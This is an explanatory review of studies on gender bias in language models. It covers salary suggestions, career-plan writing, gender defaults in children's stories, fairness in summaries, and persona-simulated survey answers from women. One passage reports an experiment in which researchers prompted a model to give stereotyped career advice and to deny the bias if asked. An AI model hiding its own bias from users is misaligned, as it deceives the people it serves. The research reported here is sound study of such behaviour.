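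Unlike the ratings, the suggested salaries did not even out. When the request stated the applicant's gender, the models suggested 1.6 per cent less for women on average, about $79 on a monthly salary of $5,000. In occupations with an especially large pay gap, the difference could reach about $186. When a name was the only sign of gender, five of the six models still suggested less for women in those occupations, while GPT-5.4 suggested more. Names had no effect in Van Koevering and Field's experiment, but they appeared only as signatures, and the outcome measured was style instead of pay.

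These results come from simulations in English, based on the American labour market, and they do not show how often real employers turn women away. Carrasco Farré notes that the differences are small, and that the pay difference is far below the actual gap between women and men. He is more concerned about scale, because a model could apply the same small difference to thousands or millions of applications.

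Stanford (2025) describes a study in *Nature* in which ChatGPT wrote résumés for hypothetical women and men from the same initial information. It made the women younger and less experienced than the men, and older men received higher ratings. This may be more serious than a change of tone, because an employer who would ignore the word "friendly" could still reject an applicant for having too few years of experience. A real applicant could catch such an error by checking the résumé.

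### People who write with a biased model

People usually edit what a model drafts, which might remove some of the bias. To test this, Hossain and colleagues deliberately biased a model and gave it to some students.

The first test involved only the model. Llama 3.3 70B wrote career plans for recent graduates based on four short biographies, each with either a woman's or a man's name and pronouns. Each biography included two agentic experiences, such as leading a debate club, and two communal ones, such as tutoring. A biased prompt described men as natural leaders and women as naturally supportive, and told the model to suggest stereotypical jobs and deny the bias if asked. A neutral prompt told the model not to suggest jobs on the basis of gender.

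Next, 123 university students each wrote a career plan for one of these graduates in a supervised room. Hossain and colleagues randomly assigned them to write alone, with the neutral model, or with the biased one. Students with a model had to send it at least three messages, but they wrote the final text themselves.

The table gives the average share of agentic sentences in each group's plans. The last column shows how often a plan recommended a job held mainly by people of the graduate's gender.

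| Written by | Plans for men | Plans for women | Stereotypical job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral model | 0.610 | 0.591 | 35% |
| Biased model | 0.631 | 0.288 | 74% |
| Students alone | 0.750 | 0.632 | 45% |
| Students with neutral model | 0.676 | 0.644 | 39% |
| Students with biased model | 0.723 | 0.481 | 71% |

The first two rows show that the model followed its instructions, which is weak evidence about its own biases. It is more informative that the biased prompt described both genders in stereotypical terms but mainly changed the plans for women. The share of agentic sentences fell by half in the women's plans and hardly changed in the men's. One possible reason is that the model's ordinary career plan already resembles the one it writes for a stereotypical man. Under the neutral prompt, it recommended male-dominated jobs to 67.5 per cent of the men and 67.5 per cent of the women. Hossain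 and colleagues see this as a male default, but it could also reflect the biographies, which mention circuit design, a hackathon and a photography business.

The neutral prompt told the model to avoid stereotypes, which most people don't do, so its results don't show what an ordinary user would get. Wan and colleagues' 2023 test of recommendation letters, which Hossain and colleagues cite, included no such instruction. Given biographies that differed only in gender, older models described men in more agentic terms and women in more communal ones. It is also unclear how much the instruction helped, because Antipov reports that asking for gender neutrality changed almost nothing in the résumé experiment.

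Students who used the biased model passed on much of its bias. They wrote about women in significantly less agentic terms than the other two groups did, and recommended stereotypical jobs more often. They also removed some of the bias, since their plans for women scored 0.481 and the model's own scored 0.288. None of them reported anything unusual about the model's suggestions, and they rated its influence on their choice of career slightly lower than the students with the neutral model did.

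Hossain and colleagues suggest that students can unknowingly internalise stereotypes in this way. The experiment cannot separate internalising from copying, because a student who pasted in the model's sentences would get the same score as one who had adopted its view. Asking the students to write a second plan without the model would help distinguish the two.

Students who wrote alone also described women in less agentic terms than men, with a gap of about 0.12. With the neutral model the gap was 0.03, and Hossain and colleagues suggest that a carefully configured assistant may reduce people's own stereotyping. But most of the narrowing came from a lower score for men, which was 0.676 instead of 0.750, while the score for women rose from 0.632 to 0.644. With about 20 plans in each cell of the table, the experiment could reliably detect only large effects, and these changes could easily be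 chance.

Almost three-quarters of the students were men, too few women took part to compare them with the men, and all the students used the same model. In 2023, Wambsganss and colleagues found no transfer of bias when students used a German-language assistant to review each other's work. Hossain and colleagues attribute this to the assistant, which showed no measurable bias. The two results are consistent, since people who write with a model can only adopt a bias that the model has.

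### Characters whose gender nobody has stated

When a request doesn't specify a character's gender, the model has to choose one or avoid it. UW News' *AI models nearly erase female characters when they write kids stories* (2026) describes a University of Washington experiment that tested this with talking animals. Six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5.1, completed a story that began with an animal saying it must go somewhere, such as a river or a shop. The researchers used seven animals and four settings and collected 23,800 responses.

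The animal was neutral or had no gender in 57 per cent of the responses, male in 41 per cent and female in 2 per cent. Among the animals with a gender, about 95 per cent were male. Gemini and GPT-5.1 made the animal male most often, in 63 and 65 per cent of responses. Olmo 3 did so in only 12 per cent, but it made 85 per cent of its animals neutral, so only about 3 per cent were female. The models made cats female more often than any other animal, but still only 7 per cent of the time.

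People also tend to make animal characters male. Melanie Walsh, the study's senior author, had earlier examined 300 popular children's books with journalists from The Pudding. Most of the common animals in them were usually male, although cats, ducks and birds were slightly more often female. When 1,300 people completed similar stories, every animal was more likely to be male. Walsh hypothesizes that AI companies have made their models use neutral wording to avoid bias in ambiguous cases, and that this has "basically erased female animal characters". The researchers could not test this hypothesis because they could observe most of the models only from the outside.

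If the hypothesis is right, a test that counts only characters wrongly assumed to be male could show an improvement even as female characters disappeared. Similarly, a rewrite can pass the ProText test after changing "she" to "they". A fair test would count female, male and neutral characters separately, as this study did.

The result does not apply directly to women, since a talking bear has no stated job, family or history. Gadhia and colleagues found that another OLMo model leaned towards women when a worker's gender was unstated. The default gender therefore seems to depend on the kind of character, and perhaps also on the model and prompt. A user who wants a female character in a draft can ask for one in the prompt.

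### Asymmetries that favour women

Fulgu and Capraro's *Surprising Gender Biases in GPT* (2024) is the best-known evidence that a model can show the opposite bias. In one of its seven experiments, GPT had to imagine who wrote each of 20 phrases with feminine stereotypes and 20 with masculine ones. It attributed masculine phrases to girls or women more often than it attributed feminine phrases to boys or men. For example, it consistently attributed a misspelled sentence about loving football to a female writer. Fulgu and Capraro suggest that this reflects a society in which efforts to bring women into traditionally male roles have gone further than efforts to bring men into traditionally female ones.

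Other experiments used moral dilemmas. GPT-4 rated abusing a man to prevent a nuclear apocalypse as more acceptable than abusing a woman. It also agreed with a woman using violence against a man for this purpose, but disagreed with a man using violence against a woman. The difference did not appear for torture. It also did not appear when GPT-4 ranked moral violations, so asking the model about its principles would not have revealed it.

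These findings show that models do not always favour men or always tie women to traditional roles. They do not contradict the résumé results, because imagining who wrote a sentence about football is a different task from describing a woman's work. The results from the moral dilemmas may even be compatible with the résumé results. A model could treat women as needing special protection and also describe them as less decisive, since both fit an old stereotype of women as vulnerable.

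Only two of the ten newer models in Bolzoni and Capraro's similar test showed the same asymmetry in the phrases, so it is also not a general property of language models.

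## Summaries compared with what real women and men said

When a model summarises an interview or a set of public comments, researchers can check the summary against what people said. This comparison is harder to interpret than one between swapped pairs, because real women and men also say different things.

In the main study of single speakers, some automatic measures favoured white men, but human raters rated the summaries of women higher. Studies of many authors have found no consistent bias towards either gender.

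### Life stories in a paragraph

Subbiah and colleagues used interviews from an American study of how adults make sense of their lives. Each person described their life as if it were a book, chapter by chapter. The interviews had never appeared online, so the models could not have learned them in training. The participants were 64 per cent women and 36 per cent men, and 57 per cent white and 43 per cent Black.

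Three small models (Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B) summarised 154 of these accounts in five to seven sentences each. The researchers prompted them to focus on how the person finds meaning in life and then to list the person's core values, which the researchers treated as themes. Each model summarised every account five times without any information about the speaker and five times with an added sentence giving the speaker's race and gender.

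The researchers first measured how closely the summaries made without this information matched the speakers' own words. Two of the scores count shared words and hardly differed between groups. The third, BERTScore, compares meaning, so it can also match paraphrases. By this score, Llama 3.1 8B's summaries were closer to white men's accounts than to white women's. Llama 3.2 3B's were closer to white men's accounts than to those of Black women and Black men. Qwen's were furthest from Black men's accounts, significantly further than from any other group's, including Black women's.

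Among speakers of the same race, the reported gender differences therefore disadvantage white women in one model and Black men in another. Subbiah and colleagues suggest that white men's closer match reflects their over-representation in American training data. That is plausible, but the stories could also explain it. Whoever is speaking, a model can more easily stay close to an account that moves neatly from one job to the next than to one that jumps back and forth.

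### Changes in tone

The researchers also measured how far each summary raised or lowered the emotions and other psychological qualities in the speaker's account. For each quality, such as the share of words about family, they calculated:

> change = 2 × (summary − interview) / (|summary| + |interview|)

"Summary" is the average score of one person's summaries, "interview" is the score of that person's own words, and the vertical bars mean that any minus sign is dropped. If 2 per cent of a woman's own words and 4 per cent of the words in her summaries are about family, the change is 2 × 2 / 6, or 0.67. A score of 0 means no change.

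Several results fit familiar stereotypes. White men's summaries showed the largest rise in competence, and summaries emphasized work more for Black women and leisure more for white women. But the models also made white men's stories more positive, and both Llama models increased language about strength and control most for Black men. All three models made Black men sound warmer. Subbiah and colleagues conclude, to their surprise, that the models altered men's emotional expression more than women's.

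This does not necessarily mean that the models treated men differently, because the formula depends on each person's original account. Suppose emotional words make up 1 per cent of a man's account and 3 per cent of a woman's, and the model raises both to 4 per cent in its summaries. His score would be 1.2 and hers 0.29. The model would have distorted his account more, but only by giving everyone the same tone. Comparing the summaries with one another, as well as with the interviews, would show whether this happened.

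Some of the differences may also be due to chance. The researchers tested dozens of measures for four groups and three models at the usual 5 per cent level, and they do not mention correcting for the number of tests. They acknowledge that many shifts are small and that some models may still be good enough to use.

### When the model knows the speaker's race and gender

Some differences in themes reflected real differences between the interviewees. Faith appeared more often in the summaries of Black interviewees, 71 per cent of whom described themselves as very spiritual, compared with 26 per cent of white interviewees. To separate such differences from the models' assumptions, Subbiah and colleagues compared summaries of the same interview with and without the sentence about the speaker. They counted the people for whom a theme appeared in at least one of the five summaries. If "hard work"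 appeared for 60 of 100 women without the sentence and for 50 with it, the shift would be minus ten percentage points.

With Llama 3.1 8B, the sentence made the theme "hard work" more likely for white men and less likely for white women. The women's descriptions of their work were the same with and without the sentence, so the change came from what the model associated with white women. This is the study's clearest evidence of bias against women, although it comes from one theme and one model.

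Llama 3.2 3B's summaries of what Black women said lost the theme of "perseverance". The effect was most consistent for Black men, as all three models' summaries of what they said lost themes of self-awareness or personal growth.

This test compares a true label with no label on the same interview, but unlike a swapped pair, it never changes the gender. Telling the model that a white woman's account came from a white man would show whether "hard work" depends on the label alone or on how the label fits the story.

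### What the psychologists found

The three psychology researchers who read eight interviews in full rated the summaries that the models wrote without the sentence about race and gender. The speakers were two Black women, two Black men, two white women and two white men. Two or three raters judged each case. The first three ratings in the table run from 1 to 4, where 4 is best. The last is the share of summaries in which raters found a gender stereotype.

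| Rating | Speakers | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Women | 3.54 | 2.96 | 2.92 |
| | Men | 2.71 | 2.46 | 2.50 |
| Warmth | Women | 2.79 | 3.21 | 2.17 |
| | Men | 2.21 | 2.38 | 2.04 |
| Competence | Women | 3.46 | 3.54 | 3.25 |
| | Men | 3.00 | 3.25 | 2.62 |
| Gender stereotypes | Women | 8% | 8% | 12% |
| | Men | 33% | 25% | 33% |

Women did better on every rating with every model. This counts against the simple view that models represent men accurately and misrepresent women. It also partly conflicts with the automatic scores, where white men's summaries gained the most in competence.

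However, the table describes only four women and four men. The 25-percentage-point gap in stereotypes for Llama 3.1 8B equals one man's summary out of four. The raters gave exactly the same rating only 58 per cent of the time. They also judged competence from the summary alone, so a man who described a life of setbacks could score low even if his summary was accurate. The accuracy ratings avoid this problem, but the four men's stories may have been harder to summarise than the four women's.

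Eight interviews are more useful for finding out what kinds of error occur. The omission of one woman's account of childhood abuse is a single case, and Subbiah and colleagues only guess that safety training caused it. The models also consistently left a brother's death out of the summaries of another interview, which safety training is unlikely to explain. The prompt may have contributed to both omissions, since it asked for a few sentences on how the person finds meaning in life. Repeating the summaries with a prompt that asks for the most important events would help test this.

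The researchers had to discard their ratings of omissions because the raters had assumed that the summaries covered the whole interview, when the models had received only the part about life chapters. The study therefore does not measure whether models leave out more of what women say than of what men say.

A larger study could start by having experts label the interviews. Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao (2023) used this method in *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias* to test how models label interviews. Sociologists had labelled 789 interviews in which Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts discussed their hopes for their children. GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models then labelled the answers, and the models' errors varied with the speaker's characteristics. If experts marked the main events in several hundred life stories, researchers could count how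 many of those events appear in the summaries of women's and men's stories.

### Fairness among many authors

A summary of a public consultation or online debate combines many people's words and leaves out most individual posts. *Fair Abstractive Summarization of Diverse Perspectives* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) defines two standards for such summaries. Under ratio fairness, each group's share of the summary matches its share of the source text, while under equal fairness, all groups have equal shares of the summary.

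Suppose 60 women and 40 men each write one post about a bus service, and a program summarizes them by picking ten. Ratio fairness requires six posts by women and four by men, and equal fairness requires five of each.

Equal fairness gives women and men the same number of posts in a summary, so individual posts can have different chances of selection. Here, each woman's post has a 5 in 60 chance (8.3 per cent) and each man's has a 5 in 40 chance (12.5 per cent). Under a common American test for discrimination in hiring, a group's selection rate should be at least 80 per cent of the highest group's. The women's rate is 67 per cent of the men's, so a summary that meets equal fairness would fail this test. If women had written only 20 of the 100 posts, equal fairness would favour them. Equal fairness makes most sense when the aim is to hear from both groups equally, and ratio fairness when each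 person should count the same.

### Early programs that picked tweets

The first tests used programs that pick whole posts instead of writing new sentences. In *Summarizing User-generated Textual Content*, Dash, Shandilya and colleagues (2018) had eight of these programs choose 50 tweets from a collection of 4,037 about the allergy drug Claritin and 50 from a collection of 488 about #MeToo, the movement against sexual harassment. The #MeToo tweets came from accounts whose owners' gender three people had agreed on after reading the names and profiles.

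The table shows the percentage of the chosen tweets that women had written.

| Program | Claritin | #MeToo |
|---|---|---|
| All tweets in the collection | 62 | 56 |
| ClusterRank | 66 | 48 |
| DSDR | 62 | 64 |
| LexRank | 68 | 68 |
| LSA | 70 | 40 |
| LUHN | 68 | 44 |
| SumBasic | 54 | 54 |
| SummaRuNNer-RNN | 66 | 46 |
| SummaRuNNer-CNN | 60 | 46 |

Five of the eight programs over-represented women in summaries of the Claritin collection, and six under-represented them in summaries of #MeToo. LSA gave women the largest share of any program in one collection and the smallest in the other. The bias therefore depends on both the program and the text, so testing a program on one collection would reveal little about its bias on another.

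The table does not show that any of the programs systematically under-represents women, although Dash and colleagues interpret it as evidence that existing programs are often unfair. With only 50 tweets, even a random selection would rarely match women's share of the collection exactly. In 95 per cent of random draws, women's share would fall between about 49 and 75 per cent for Claritin and between about 43 and 69 per cent for #MeToo. Only LSA's result for #MeToo lies outside these ranges, and chance alone would produce about one such result in 16. The programs may still under-represent women in a particular summary.

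The researchers tried three remedies. The first summarises the women's and men's tweets separately and joins the results, which can repeat points that both groups made. The second reorders a program's ranking of the tweets to meet a quota. The third, FairSumm, looks for the summary that covers the most material with the least repetition, within a quota for each gender. To discourage repetition, it groups similar tweets into clusters and scores each cluster by the square root of the total value of the tweets chosen from it. If each tweet is worth 1, the first from a cluster adds 1 point and the second adds only 0.41.

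The quotas did not make the summaries worse. On #MeToo, FairSumm's overlap with summaries written by three people (where 1 is a perfect match) was 0.57 without a quota, 0.61 with equal numbers of women's and men's tweets, and 0.65 with proportional numbers. The rise was smaller on Claritin. The method requires each author's gender to be labelled. When the researchers deliberately gave 30 per cent of the #MeToo tweets the wrong gender label, a summary that should have had 25 tweets by women had 29 on average.

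### Language models that combine posts

A language model writes new sentences, so one sentence may draw on posts by both women and men. Zhang and colleagues estimated each group's share of the summary by comparing it with the women's tweets and with the men's, using shared words and two measures of similarity in meaning. They called a summary unfair if any group's share fell below 80 per cent of its share of the source text. To meet this threshold, a summary of the 100 posts about buses would need a share of at least 48 per cent for women and at least 32 per cent for men.

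Researchers tested eight models on sets of the Claritin tweets. Depending on the model, 62 to 68 per cent of the summaries were unfair (66 per cent for GPT-4). They examined GPT-3.5 more closely and found that it under-represented women and men about equally often.

A summariser that ignored gender could have a similarly high rate of unfair summaries. Suppose it makes five points, each drawn at random from posts of which 60 per cent are by women. Only a summary with exactly three points from women and two from men would count as fair. Chance produces that mix 35 per cent of the time, so the other 65 per cent would count as unfair. The comparison is rough, because the researchers measured words and meaning rather than separate points. Still, it suggests that which gender the errors favour matters more than how many errors there are, and GPT-3.5's errors were balanced between women and men.

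People do not necessarily write fairer summaries than AI models. On product and restaurant reviews, where reviewers were grouped by rating or opinion, human-written summaries failed the test of shared words more often than GPT-3.5's did.

Zhang and colleagues tried three ways to make GPT-3.5's summaries of the Claritin tweets fairer. Raising the temperature, which makes word choice more random, reduced unfairness but risked making the text harder to read. Three-sentence summaries were fairer than shorter or longer ones. Adding a definition of fairness to the prompt reduced the share of unfair summaries, as measured by shared words, from 51 to 47 per cent.

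The researchers also tracked how many percentage points each group fell, on average, below its share of the source text. Their figures imply that the two groups' shortfalls were about 7.7 and 7.4 points without the definition and about 8.2 and 6.2 with it. The definition therefore reduced the average shortfall but left one gender worse off, and the researchers do not report which.

Later researchers have applied similar tests to newer models, but mostly to political views and product ratings. *REFER* (Huang, Fayek and Zhang, 2025) used the same measures on political tweets and product reviews. In one comparison using a plain prompt, every model from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o produced between 55 and 58 per cent unfair summaries. Newer models barely improved on this measure, perhaps because short summaries fail it so easily. These results do not show how the newer models treat women's and men's posts.

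### Women's share or women's views

A summary can satisfy ratio fairness and still leave out what women said. Suppose 60 women and 40 men wrote about the buses. Thirty of the women and five of the men feel unsafe at the stops at night, and everyone else complains about delays. A summary of six posts by women and four by men, all about delays, gives women exactly their share but omits the point that half of them made. A summary made up only of men's posts could include that point.

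In the real tweets about Claritin, women mentioned serious side effects, such as heart palpitations and shortness of breath, that men did not. In the #MeToo collection, Dash and colleagues report that most women's tweets supported the movement and described women's experiences, while many men's tweets warned of harmful side effects such as false accusations. Counting how many women and men a summary draws on would not show whether it includes the side effects that only women mentioned.

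In *Fairness for Whom?*, Shandilya, Dash and colleagues (2021) asked three women and three men to read 50 #MeToo tweets, half by women and half by men, and list the opinions they found. The readers then judged the fairness of eight summaries, each made up of 15 tweets, with between 0 and 14 tweets by men. Nobody told them who had written the tweets. Their judgements did not follow the balance of women and men, and the reason they gave most often was how well the summary represented the different opinions. With tweets about the 2016 US presidential election, by contrast, their judgements closely followed the balance between supporters of the two parties.

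The readers also rated how well each summary covered each opinion on their lists. The more unequal the coverage, the more of them had called the summary very unfair, with a correlation of 0.94 for #MeToo. This correlation is less reliable than its size suggests, because it is based on eight summaries and the same six people made both sets of judgements.

The study does not show that women's share is unimportant, because readers could not tell when women were absent from a summary. They might have judged an all-male summary of #MeToo differently if it had carried the authors' names. Their judgements are also hard to reconcile with the earlier finding that women's and men's tweets expressed very different opinions. If most of the tweets differed in this way, changing the balance of authors should have changed the opinions covered, and readers should have noticed. Perhaps women's and men's views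 overlapped more than the examples suggest, or FairSumm kept a range of opinions in every summary because it selects for variety.

There are good reasons to count authors all the same. A count does not require anyone to decide which views belong to women, a decision that could itself rely on stereotypes. It also protects women whose views are the same as men's, since they too have a claim to be heard. And where a summary quotes people by name, women's share determines who appears to have taken part. (A post by a woman is also different from a post about women. Wanjari, Kamal and colleagues (2026), in *EquiSumm*, balance tweets by the gender they discuss and disregard the author's.)

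When a model writes a summary without names, though, women's share has little meaning to a reader, who sees only which points survived. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization*, offer a measure that comes closer to this. They count a post as covered by a sentence if the sentence's content follows from the post, whoever wrote it. One sentence can then cover many posts that make the same point, and the summary does not need to repeat a point to give a large group its share. Their measure of unfairness is:

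> EC = average over groups of |coverage of all posts − coverage of the group's posts|

Coverage is the chance that a randomly chosen sentence of the summary covers a randomly chosen post. If a summary of the bus posts has one sentence, about delays, it covers 30 of the 60 women's posts (50 per cent), 35 of the 40 men's (87.5 per cent) and 65 per cent of all posts. The unfairness score is the average difference between each group's coverage and the overall figure. Here the differences are 15 and 22.5 points, so the score is 18.75, which shows the loss that ratio fairness missed. Adding a sentence about safety at night brings coverage to 50 per cent for both women and men, and the score falls to zero.

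Li and colleagues also check whether the same group is under-represented across a collection of summaries, which distinguishes a consistent bias from errors that cancel out. They tested 13 models and found that most over-represented particular groups, but the groups were defined by political ideology, stance and sentiment. No known study has applied the measure to women's and men's posts.

Coverage gives little weight to rare views. If 3 of the 60 women had reported that a driver harassed them, leaving this out would hardly change the women's score, although it may be the most important thing in the posts. Models seem to neglect unusual views. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), 18 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, summarised 1,000 Americans' opinions on each of two questions, about tariffs and about how AI had changed their lives. The researchers trained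 a program on human judgements to score, from 0 to 1, how well a summary represented each person's opinion. Scores were lower for people who thought most Americans disagreed with them, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. When the researchers instead identified unusual opinions by their wording, the average gaps were 0.03 and 0.04. When they formed groups of the same size at random, the gap was at most 0.002.

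These gaps are small, and the study did not compare women with men. They could still matter for women in a mixed group. A concern that mostly women share, such as safety at the bus stops, is often a minority view in the whole group even when half the women hold it. The researchers also suggest that models overlook people who express themselves with less confidence, such as by writing "I'm not sure". Van Koevering and Field cite research showing that women hedge more than men on average, so a model that overlooked hedged opinions would lose more of what women said, though this remains a conjecture.

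Researchers could test whether summaries drop women's views more often than men's by using posts by people whose gender is known. They would count how many women and men hold each view in the posts. They would then choose views that are equally common overall, some held mostly by women and others mostly by men, and record how often each one appears in repeated summaries. If the women's views disappeared more often, the researchers could rewrite the hedged posts in a more confident style and summarise them again to see whether the wording or the subject had caused the loss.

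## Models asked to speak as women, compared with women's own answers

Some researchers and firms use persona prompts, such as "Speak from the perspective of a woman living in America", to get survey or interview answers without asking any women. Unlike a summary of a real interview, a simulated answer has no source text, so the only way to check it is to ask real women the same question.

The main attraction of simulated respondents is cost. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) notes that a model can imitate in minutes a survey that would take months and thousands of dollars. Product teams use simulated respondents to choose features, and marketers use them to test messages. *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026) discusses simulated focus groups for political campaigns. *Quantifying Risk of Epistemic Harm from the Use of AI Surrogates* (Arif Khan, Sivakumar and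 colleagues) mentions an ethical benefit in sensitive research. For example, someone studying domestic violence could test distressing questions on a model before asking survivors.

### Why simulated answers might misrepresent women

*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) starts from the premise that researchers recruit representative samples because people's identities and experiences affect their answers. A model that replaces those people therefore has to reproduce those effects.

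Their next premise is that training text rarely identifies its author's gender. A woman who writes about gun control online usually has no reason to mention that she is a woman. Text that does contain the word "woman" may be by a woman or by a man writing about women. A prompt to answer as a woman therefore draws on both kinds of text, and the answer may resemble what outsiders think women believe, which Wang and colleagues call misportrayal.

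They also argue that training rewards the most likely text, so a model will give a narrower range of answers than people do. They call this flattening. It could hide differences among women, such as those between Black and white women.

The mathematics of pretraining does not fully support this second argument. The penalty in pretraining is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the text that came next. Suppose 60 per cent of women give one answer and 40 per cent give another. A model that predicts that split has an average penalty of 0.67, while one that predicts 90 and 10 per cent has 0.98. Pretraining therefore rewards a model for matching the real spread of answers. Post-training is a more likely cause of flattening. *Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026) cites research in which tuning on human preferences reduced the variety of a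 model's output.

### Women's answers and men's imitations

Wang and colleagues recruited 3,200 people in the United States to test both predictions. For each of 16 identities, 100 people with the identity answered as themselves, and 100 people without it imitated someone who had it. Nearly all those imitating women were men. Four models from 2023 (Llama 2 7B, Wizard Vicuna 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4) then answered each question 100 times under each persona prompt.

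As a hypothetical example, a woman who hunts might answer a question about gun control by writing that she supports background checks but would never give up her rifle. A man imitating a woman might write about a mother's fear of school shootings. If a model asked to speak as a woman also wrote about a mother's fear, its answer would be closer to the man's imitation than to the woman's own answer.

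The researchers removed phrases such as "as a woman" and compared the answers on six measures. Two counted shared words, two compared meaning, and two used a five-point scale from conservative to liberal. The political questions for women were about immigration and gun regulation. Testing four models on these two questions with six measures gave 48 comparisons. In 26 of them, the model's answers were significantly closer to the imitations than to women's own answers. Chance alone would produce about one such result. The count was 32 for non-binary people and 15 for white people.

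These 26 results are not independent, because they come from the same two questions and the same 200 people. The researchers also asked what it is like to be a woman in America today. In most comparisons on this kind of question, the models' answers were closer to the imitations for white people, non-binary people and people with impaired vision, but not for women. For many of the identities, the imitations barely differed from people's own answers, so a model can be significantly closer to the imitations without misrepresenting the group by much.

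Another problem is that some of the imitators probably used a chatbot. One of the researchers read the answers about life in America and judged that a model had probably written 8 of the 100 imitations of women, but none of the women's own answers. Wang and colleagues kept the suspect answers in the data. If the same men used a chatbot for the political questions, their imitations would resemble the models' answers for a reason unrelated to stereotypes. This could especially affect the two measures based on the closest human answer, since a single chatbot answer could be the closest match for many of the model's. Repeating the analysis without the suspect answers would show how much they matter.

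The evidence that models flatten variation is stronger. All four models gave less varied answers than people did on nearly every measure. In 100 answers to a question, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to use only three of the five points on the scale. A campaign that questioned 100 simulated women could therefore conclude that women agree with one another far more than they do.

Wang and colleagues found no misportrayal in annotation tasks, where people label or reword a text. In the gender task, participants reworded complaints positively, including one about getting through the day on two hours' sleep. Gender made little difference to how people or models did this, so there was little for a model to misportray. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a similar finding by Hu and Collier, that characteristics such as gender, age and education explained less than 10 per cent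 of the variation in people's annotations for most subjective tasks. Wang and colleagues accept that using models to simulate people may be reasonable for some annotation work.

### Whether a different prompt helps

Wang and colleagues tried replacing the identity in the prompt with a name, such as Ebony Washington for a Black woman or Emily Miller for a white woman. They reasoned that online text is more often linked to its author's name than to a statement of the author's identity. Names usually brought the models' answers closer to those of real Black women and Black men, but helped less for white women and white men. The researchers did not test names for women as a whole.

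The researchers also raised GPT-4's temperature to make its word choices more random. At a temperature of 1.4, its answers contained as many unusual word sequences as people's did, but only because the text had become nonsense. The answers still varied less in meaning than people's.

Some researchers give models demographic identities only to get a wider range of ideas, for example when testing a product. Wang and colleagues found that prompts with invented life details, personality types or star signs produced at least as wide a range. A designer who wants varied reactions to an app therefore does not need to ask a model to speak as a woman, which risks treating gender as the source of the differences.

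*The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (Lutz, Sen and colleagues, 2025) compared nine kinds of persona prompt on five newer open models. A prompt could name the identity directly, list it as a survey form would, or imply it with a title and surname such as "Ms. Hernandez". It could also tell the model to be the person, ask it to think of such a person, or present the details in an interview for the model to continue. Names and the interview format made self-descriptions less stereotyped in all five models.

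Self-descriptions for male personas were among the most varied, and those for non-binary personas were the least varied. Words typical of the white women's self-descriptions included "blonde", "slender" and "yoga", while the white men's included "straightforward", "computer" and "beer".

Lutz and colleagues also compared simulated answers to 100 survey questions with those of real Americans. Their score measures how far the simulated answers would have to move along the answer scale to match the real ones, so lower is better. Random answers scored 0.25. The best model, OLMo 2 7B, averaged 0.15 for white women and 0.16 for white men, 0.12 for both Black women and men, and 0.13 for both Hispanic women and men. This is evidence against a general failure to simulate women's opinions. The interview format improved the model's average from 0.14 to 0.12 when the prompt stated the identity, but names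 made no clear difference.

Two larger models, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B, did worse than random. In 88 per cent of cases, Llama gave a single answer a probability of more than 99.9 per cent. It was good at identifying the majority opinion but gave almost no probability to other answers, so its results would leave out women with minority views.

### Tests of newer models

No known study has repeated the comparison between women's answers and men's imitations on the leading models of 2026. Related tests suggest that newer models still make groups look too uniform.

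Chen and colleagues tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Llama models on questions from American and international surveys. They measured how much of the variation in answers a characteristic explains:

> η² = variation between groups / (variation between groups + variation within groups)

Political views explained about 10 per cent of the variation in real Americans' attitudes to gender roles, but 60 to 69 per cent of the variation in the models' answers. A simulated conservative woman is therefore much more likely than a real one to express the view of women's roles that people expect of conservatives.

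Flattening can cause this, although Chen and colleagues present the two as opposites. Suppose women average 3.2 on a five-point scale and men average 2.8, with a standard deviation of 1 within each group. Gender then explains about 4 per cent of the variation (0.04 / 1.04). If a model keeps both averages but reduces the standard deviation to 0.2, gender explains 50 per cent (0.04 / 0.08). Women and men look more different because the model has removed most of the disagreement within each group. The models tested also exaggerated the gaps between groups by a factor of two to four.

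On the American questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly predicted 56 per cent of individual answers when asked for a single answer. Picking the most common answer among people with similar characteristics was correct for 59 per cent. When the researchers instead asked for a probability for each option, the models closely matched the overall spread of American opinion. A model can therefore represent the public as a whole fairly and still misrepresent individual women.

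Suchecki and Florès found a similar pattern in Europe. They built each of 14,000 personas from the characteristics of one real respondent to the European Social Survey, then compared the models' answers to 15 attitude questions with that respondent's answers.

| | Real people | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the typical answer for the profile | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
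| Correlation with the matched person's answer | | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| Variation explained by the profile, relative to all variation in people's answers | 19% | 62% | 47% |

The models gave answers closer to the typical one than real people did, but predicted individual people's answers poorly. Asking again did not help much, because the models' repeated answers varied only 12 per cent as much as people's answers do after accounting for their profiles. Suchecki and Florès conclude that simulation can help test questionnaires and compare broad groups, but not study differences within a group.

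Other results suggest that a persona sometimes has too little effect. In *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026), replacing a persona's entire demographic identity moved a model's answers by less than 2 per cent of their error. Asking such a model to speak as a woman would hardly change its answer. Whether a model exaggerates gender or ignores it may depend on the model, the prompt and the question, so a test of one combination is weak evidence about another.

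Few of these studies report results for women separately. Smith (2026), in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, reports for the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, that simulated surveys estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. *Misalignment of LLM-Generated Personas with Human Perceptions in Low-Resource Settings* (2025) does report separate results for male and female personas, all from Bangladesh. GPT-4.1 scored 80 per cent for both, but six other models were less accurate for the female persona, by 7 to 20 percentage points. The scores appear to be based on 15 answers, so each gap may be only one to three answers. People nevertheless tended to rate the female persona highest for empathy and likability, which suggests that they can find a simulated woman appealing even when she is inaccurate.

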